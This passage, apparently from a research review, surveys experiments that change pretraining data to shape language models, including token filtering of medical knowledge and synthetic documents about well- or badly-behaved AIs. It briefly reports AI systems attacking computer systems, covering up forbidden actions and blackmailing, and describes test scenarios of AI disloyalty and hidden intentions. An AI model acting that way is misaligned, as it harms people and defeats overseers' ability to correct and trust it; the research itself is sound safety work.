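Kutasov and colleagues applied these methods to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but most of their controlled experiments used smaller models. They warn that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because a model can do better on average across an audit and still behave badly in a kind of situation that neither the training nor the audit included.

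Results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also suggest caution about documents. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored much the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Anthropic's documents described one named character in detail, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour. Either difference might explain why Anthropic's results were better.

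## Four experiments that change the corpus itself

DoReMi changed how often a model trained on each source but did not change the text, and most other corrections begin after the model has learned from the whole corpus. Some researchers have instead changed the text or its labels before or during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) introduced the idea of training on human preferences from the start. Korbak and colleagues marked every sentence of a corpus as good or bad.

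The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of this marked text and started every generation with the "good" marker. The model's outputs had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Deleting the low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it weakened the model's general abilities more than any other method. Marking the bad text instead of deleting it lets the model still learn from it.

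The researchers also tried introducing the markers late. On a task about not revealing personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is far more data than fine-tuning usually uses. When another model searched for prompts that would make these models leak personal information, the model with markers from the start leaked as much after ten rounds as a late-marked model did after one.

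The marker gives the model an explicit label to use during training, but it records only a classifier's score for one trait. Korbak and colleagues' models were also tiny. The four experiments below used larger models and changed the corpus in other ways.

### The same data, introduced earlier

A company with 300 million tokens of its own text, such as legal filings, would normally fine-tune an existing model on them. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) mixed datasets of this size into pretraining and then fine-tuned on them as usual, a method they call specialised pretraining. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers to include their data in pretraining.

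The researchers pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Most of this was general web text, and between 0.1% and 5% came from one of three datasets: music in written notation, chemistry, or mathematical proofs. If T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ the dataset's share and D its size, the model passes over the dataset

E = δT / D

times. A share of 2% therefore means about 13 passes. The baseline model trained on general text alone, then fine-tuned on the same dataset. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both kinds of model and stopped fine-tuning when the loss on held-out text from the dataset stopped falling, so the baseline could make as many passes as it benefited from.

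| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The specialised music model's loss was only 2% lower than the baseline's, but it reached the baseline's final loss after about 114 billion tokens instead of 200 billion. Accuracy also rose, by up to 6 points on multiple-choice mathematics and up to 4 on music theory.

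The 133% in the last column is a share of the gap between two ordinary models of different sizes. If a 1.5% improvement is 133% of that gap, the gap was about 1.1%, and the small model's loss was only about 0.4% lower than the large one's. DatologyAI's blog post, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), incorrectly describes this result as the small model beating the large one by 33%.

Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. In fine-tuning, the model trained only on the dataset, and held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. Pretraining mixed the same examples with general text, and a model that had already trained on them 33 times this way still overfitted less during fine-tuning than the baseline. It also started fine-tuning with a lower loss, needed less adjustment and forgot less general knowledge. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning helped the baseline,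 but a specialised model without this mixture still did better.

Too much repetition does eventually hurt. The researchers model the held-out loss during pretraining as the sum of a falling training loss and a growing gap between training and held-out text. In simplified notation, for a fixed share δ,

L(T) = A T⁻ᵃ + C + B Tᵇ

where all the constants are positive. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which more pretraining starts to make the loss worse:

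T* = (aA / bB)^(1/(a+b))

A larger share of the dataset makes the gap grow faster, so this point comes earlier. With music, a 10% share worked best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, while 2% worked best beyond 240 billion. Using only runs with shares up to 5%, the researchers correctly predicted that a model trained with a 10% share would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

The method also needs enough data. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit shrank in longer runs and sometimes became a loss. For the 30-million-token set, mixing in the music only during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. The dataset has to contain something the corpus lacks. In a smaller experiment on translation from English to Japanese, early exposure to translated text reduced the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5%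 when only a thousandth was.

Pretraining a small specialised model costs more than fine-tuning a larger existing one. The researchers estimate that the small model makes up the difference after about a trillion tokens of use, because it is cheaper to run. But the larger model in their comparison, with 3 billion parameters, had trained on only 200 billion tokens. A customer today could fine-tune an open model such as Olmo 3 7B, which had about 30 times as much pretraining, and the experiments do not show that a small specialised model would beat the result.

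### Turning a corpus into questions and answers

Specialised pretraining leaves the examples themselves unchanged. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (*FineInstructions*, 2026) instead rewrote the corpus into instructions with answers, the format developers usually reserve for fine-tuning, and pretrained only on these.

One of their source documents is an old email from a mailing list for people with diabetes. It quotes someone who says that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and dry mouth. Jill replies that she knows this, has no sign of gum disease and is not going to floss five times a day. An advertisement and a request for donations follow. The email passes through these steps:

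| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Making templates | A small model has already turned about 18 million real questions and requests into templates. One asks what effects a condition has, with a blank for the condition. |
| Matching | A second model finds six templates that suit different parts of the document. |
| Filling in | A third model puts "diabetes" in the blank and marks the passage that answers the question. A program then copies the passage. At least 80% of an answer has to be copied text. |
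| Judging | A fourth model grades the pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a 4 or 5 stay in the data. |

The result is the question "what effects does diabetes have?" and an answer about gum disease and dry mouth, with the original spelling mistakes. The rewrite removes the advertisement, but it also removes Jill's reply, which was the email's only evidence that gum disease isn't inevitable. Someone asking this question would also want to know how diabetes affects the rest of the body. Copying text limits what the rewriting model can invent, but it can't supply information missing from the source.

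Patel and colleagues produced more than a billion such pairs. They then pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens from the original documents, from their own pairs and from other researchers' rewritten versions. These are the results for a corpus of about 300 billion tokens:

| Pretraining data | MixEval accuracy | MT-Bench-101 score (out of 10) | Comparisons won by the FineInstructions model |
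|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Documents with questions added | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's mix of rewriting methods | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

MixEval combines questions from many academic tests, while the other two columns show AI judges' ratings of answers to ordinary requests. The advantage on MixEval also held for models with 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The smallest FineInstructions model scored 31.9%, almost as high as the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original documents.

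Patel and colleagues suggest that the new format helps a model absorb knowledge, but the detailed scores only partly support this. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without offering answer options, the FineInstructions model scored 20.9% and the ordinary one 20.4%. The large gains came on tests such as the multiple-choice MMLU, where accuracy rose from 28.0% to 45.2%. Guessing gives about 25%, so the ordinary model may have learned more than its multiple-choice answers reflected. When the models were trained on four passes over a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, the new format did raise the TriviaQA score, from 3.2% to 13.2%.

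A comparison with ordinary pretraining followed by instruction tuning would help separate these effects, because developers normally build models that way. None of the baselines was instruction-tuned. LIMA's results suggest that tuning on a thousand good examples might have closed part of the gap.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, used similar rewriting only for fine-tuning. They looked for kinds of text that were common in the pretraining corpus but rare in the fine-tuning data, and had a 72-billion-parameter model turn that text into instructions and answers. Adding these raised the average score across eight tests by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia. When the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at its original size, OLMo's gain fell to 2.1 points. The models and tests differed from those used in the experiments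 on rewriting the whole corpus, so these figures can't show whether doing that is worth the extra work.

### An instruction as a label

During training, the model sees the question about diabetes, which describes what its answer is for. The question also changes what the model learns from the answer. In the original email, the word "diabetes" might have a probability of 0.05, so the gradient step would push its score up by 0.95. After a question about diabetes, its probability might be 0.9, so the step would push its score up by only 0.1. A larger share of the training signal then comes from the words for gum disease, which contain the requested information.

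An instruction therefore comes closer to representing a capability explicitly than anything in an ordinary web page. But it states a request, and a single request can involve several capabilities. This answer trains the model to recall a medical fact, to open by restating the question and to misspell "accompanied". The loss treats the instruction as more context, and nothing limits the change in the model to what the instruction describes.

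Instructions make a corpus easier to sort. Patel and colleagues had a language model classify the templates behind their pairs and found that 36.6% concerned science, 10.4% medicine, 0.58% mathematics and 0.25% code. Since 0.58% of a billion instructions is still about 6 million, a developer could give the mathematics instructions more weight, much as skill-based selection did with a few thousand competition problems. Patel and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model answered almost none of the 40 school mathematics questions in MixEval.

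### Removing a subject token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed data from the corpus, rather than adding to it as rewriting does, so that the model would never acquire the unwanted capability. This avoids the problem of wrappers, where fine-tuning affects when a model uses a capability but doesn't remove it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

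An article about growing vegetables without soil may mention E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A filter that works on whole documents has to either delete the article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, in two ways. In loss masking, they gave medical tokens a weight of zero in the loss but left them in the text as context. In removal, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

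To label the tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They had Claude describe what each of the autoencoder's features responds to, and kept 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded at least four standard deviations more strongly than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens where at least one medical feature was active, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

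This procedure is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers labelled 8.2 million tokens and used them to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the context. It agreed with about 89% of the original labels, which themselves contain errors.

They then pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. To measure the damage to medical knowledge, they used unfiltered models to estimate how little computation it would take to predict medical text as badly as each filtered model did. For the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's training computation to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token removal.

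When developers balance a model's size and its data efficiently, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The second figure, a factor of 7,000, therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact factor of 7,000 apparently depends on extending a trend beyond the measured range.

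The filtered models also scored close to guessing on two sets of medical examination questions. When asked about bone cysts, one model called them a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. At equal loss on medical text, it did less damage to biology than document filtering.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

The alternative after pretraining is unlearning, in which a developer fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its representation of a subject. Rathi and Radford applied a strong unlearning method to an unfiltered model, then fine-tuned it and the filtered models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as the original unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach that level as the unlearned model,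 while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered whole documents about biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Rathi and Radford note that the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, a weakness that safeguards added after pretraining did not have.

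Filtering and suppression can also work together. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on a filtered corpus and regularly interrupted training with steps that raised the loss on medical text, which amounts to giving that text a negative weight. At a billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

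### When the labels are wrong

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels. If a classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first few additional errors weakened the filter considerably, and later ones had less effect. A model evidently learns a lot from a small amount of text that the filter misses.

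A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical. Suppose a corpus has 100 medical tokens and 900 others. A cautious filter might remove 80 of the medical tokens and 10 of the others, while an aggressive one might remove 98 and 300. The aggressive filter would leave 2 medical tokens instead of 20, but it would also remove a third of the others. In the experiments, aggressive filtering hurt performance on other text, but larger models made up for much of the loss.

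The labels could also be fairly crude. When each token was given the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting classifiers produced only slightly worse filters. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could even outperform the weaker classifiers that had labelled their training data.

Even a perfect classifier would identify only tokens about medicine, which are not necessarily the ones that make a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics might help a model interpret a clinical trial without containing any medical words. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by influence scores instead, but Luo and colleagues' experiments show that these scores are an uncertain guide to changing a model.

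### Why filtered models still learned to refuse

A model that knows no medicine would presumably have trouble recognising the medical questions it should refuse, just as models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognising toxicity. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then gave them new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests poorly, and refused both almost equally often.

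Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered models because the models only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, since an insult can consist entirely of common words. They tested this explanation by checking whether the models' activations distinguished neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models did this much less well than the unfiltered one, although they could distinguish medicine from other subjects. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse a whole subject, but training it to discuss one branch of medicine and avoid another will be harder.

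### Documents about well-behaved AIs

A filter can look for medical vocabulary, but an AI's tendency to deceive people or resist shutdown is less tied to particular words. Web text contains many stories and warnings about AIs that do these things. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether this text makes models behave worse, and whether documents about well-behaved AIs make them behave better.

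The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1% of the data. One model's documents show AIs choosing the harmful action in high-stakes situations, and the other's show them choosing the good one. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative. For a third model, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data.

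The test has 4,174 questions, each with one good and one harmful action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action:

| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
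|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular situations.

All four models then received the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Post-training reduced misalignment in the worse models but slightly increased it in the best one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to Olmo 3's safety data, which mostly trains a model to refuse harmful requests and contains little about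 an AI seeking power.

The model trained with documents about harmful AIs was also better than the unfiltered one after post-training. The researchers compare this with findings that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to correct later, as in the experiment with posts from 4chan.

### Small models and synthetic stories

The answers in this experiment are a weak measure of how an AI would act. Each question had two options, shown in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave. The documents may also have mainly taught the model which answer people expect from an AI. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. They also ran each pretraining experiment only once and used no reinforcement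 learning in post-training.

Synthetic stories are also ambiguous, because an AI that behaves well in a story could have good values or could be waiting for a better opportunity. The explanations in the documents may favour the first reading, but a test that asks the model to choose between two described actions can't show which reading it learned.

Later studies, including those by OpenAI and Anthropic, disagree about how well such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites work in which the effects were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. *Special Persona Training*, a post by the maker of a collection of positive AI stories, calls the first results from this research "mildly positive".

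A commenter on the researchers' post about *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that filtering out discussion of AI would make models better behaved at first but also indirectly cause new kinds of misalignment. The experiment neither confirms nor rules this out.

The additional documents also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. After post-training, its average score on seven tests was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% when the documents were present throughout pretraining, but only to 83% when they were added near the end.

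### The price of correcting early

Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 GPU. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took roughly 50 times as long, and a developer can't repeat a run that size for every filter mistake or unwanted behaviour found in testing. Claude's blackmail came to light only after pretraining, but Anthropic could still reduce it with a small set of new examples.

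A developer also has to know what to filter before the run starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, classification errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering, and finds it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Some capabilities are hard to separate even in principle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, which draw on much of the same knowledge, so a model with no understanding of attacks would be little help to a defender.

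Changing the data only near the end of pretraining takes less work but gives up some of the benefit. Tice and colleagues continued training a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs and half repeated from midtraining. After post-training, and without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had such documents throughout. This approach used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer could repeat it without pretraining again. Baek and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear benefit from starting early for chemistry, music and proofs, provided the dataset was large enough.

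Early correction also can't protect a model from every later problem. Tice and colleagues found that the documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. They regard methods applied late in training, such as inoculation prompting, as the best available defence against it.
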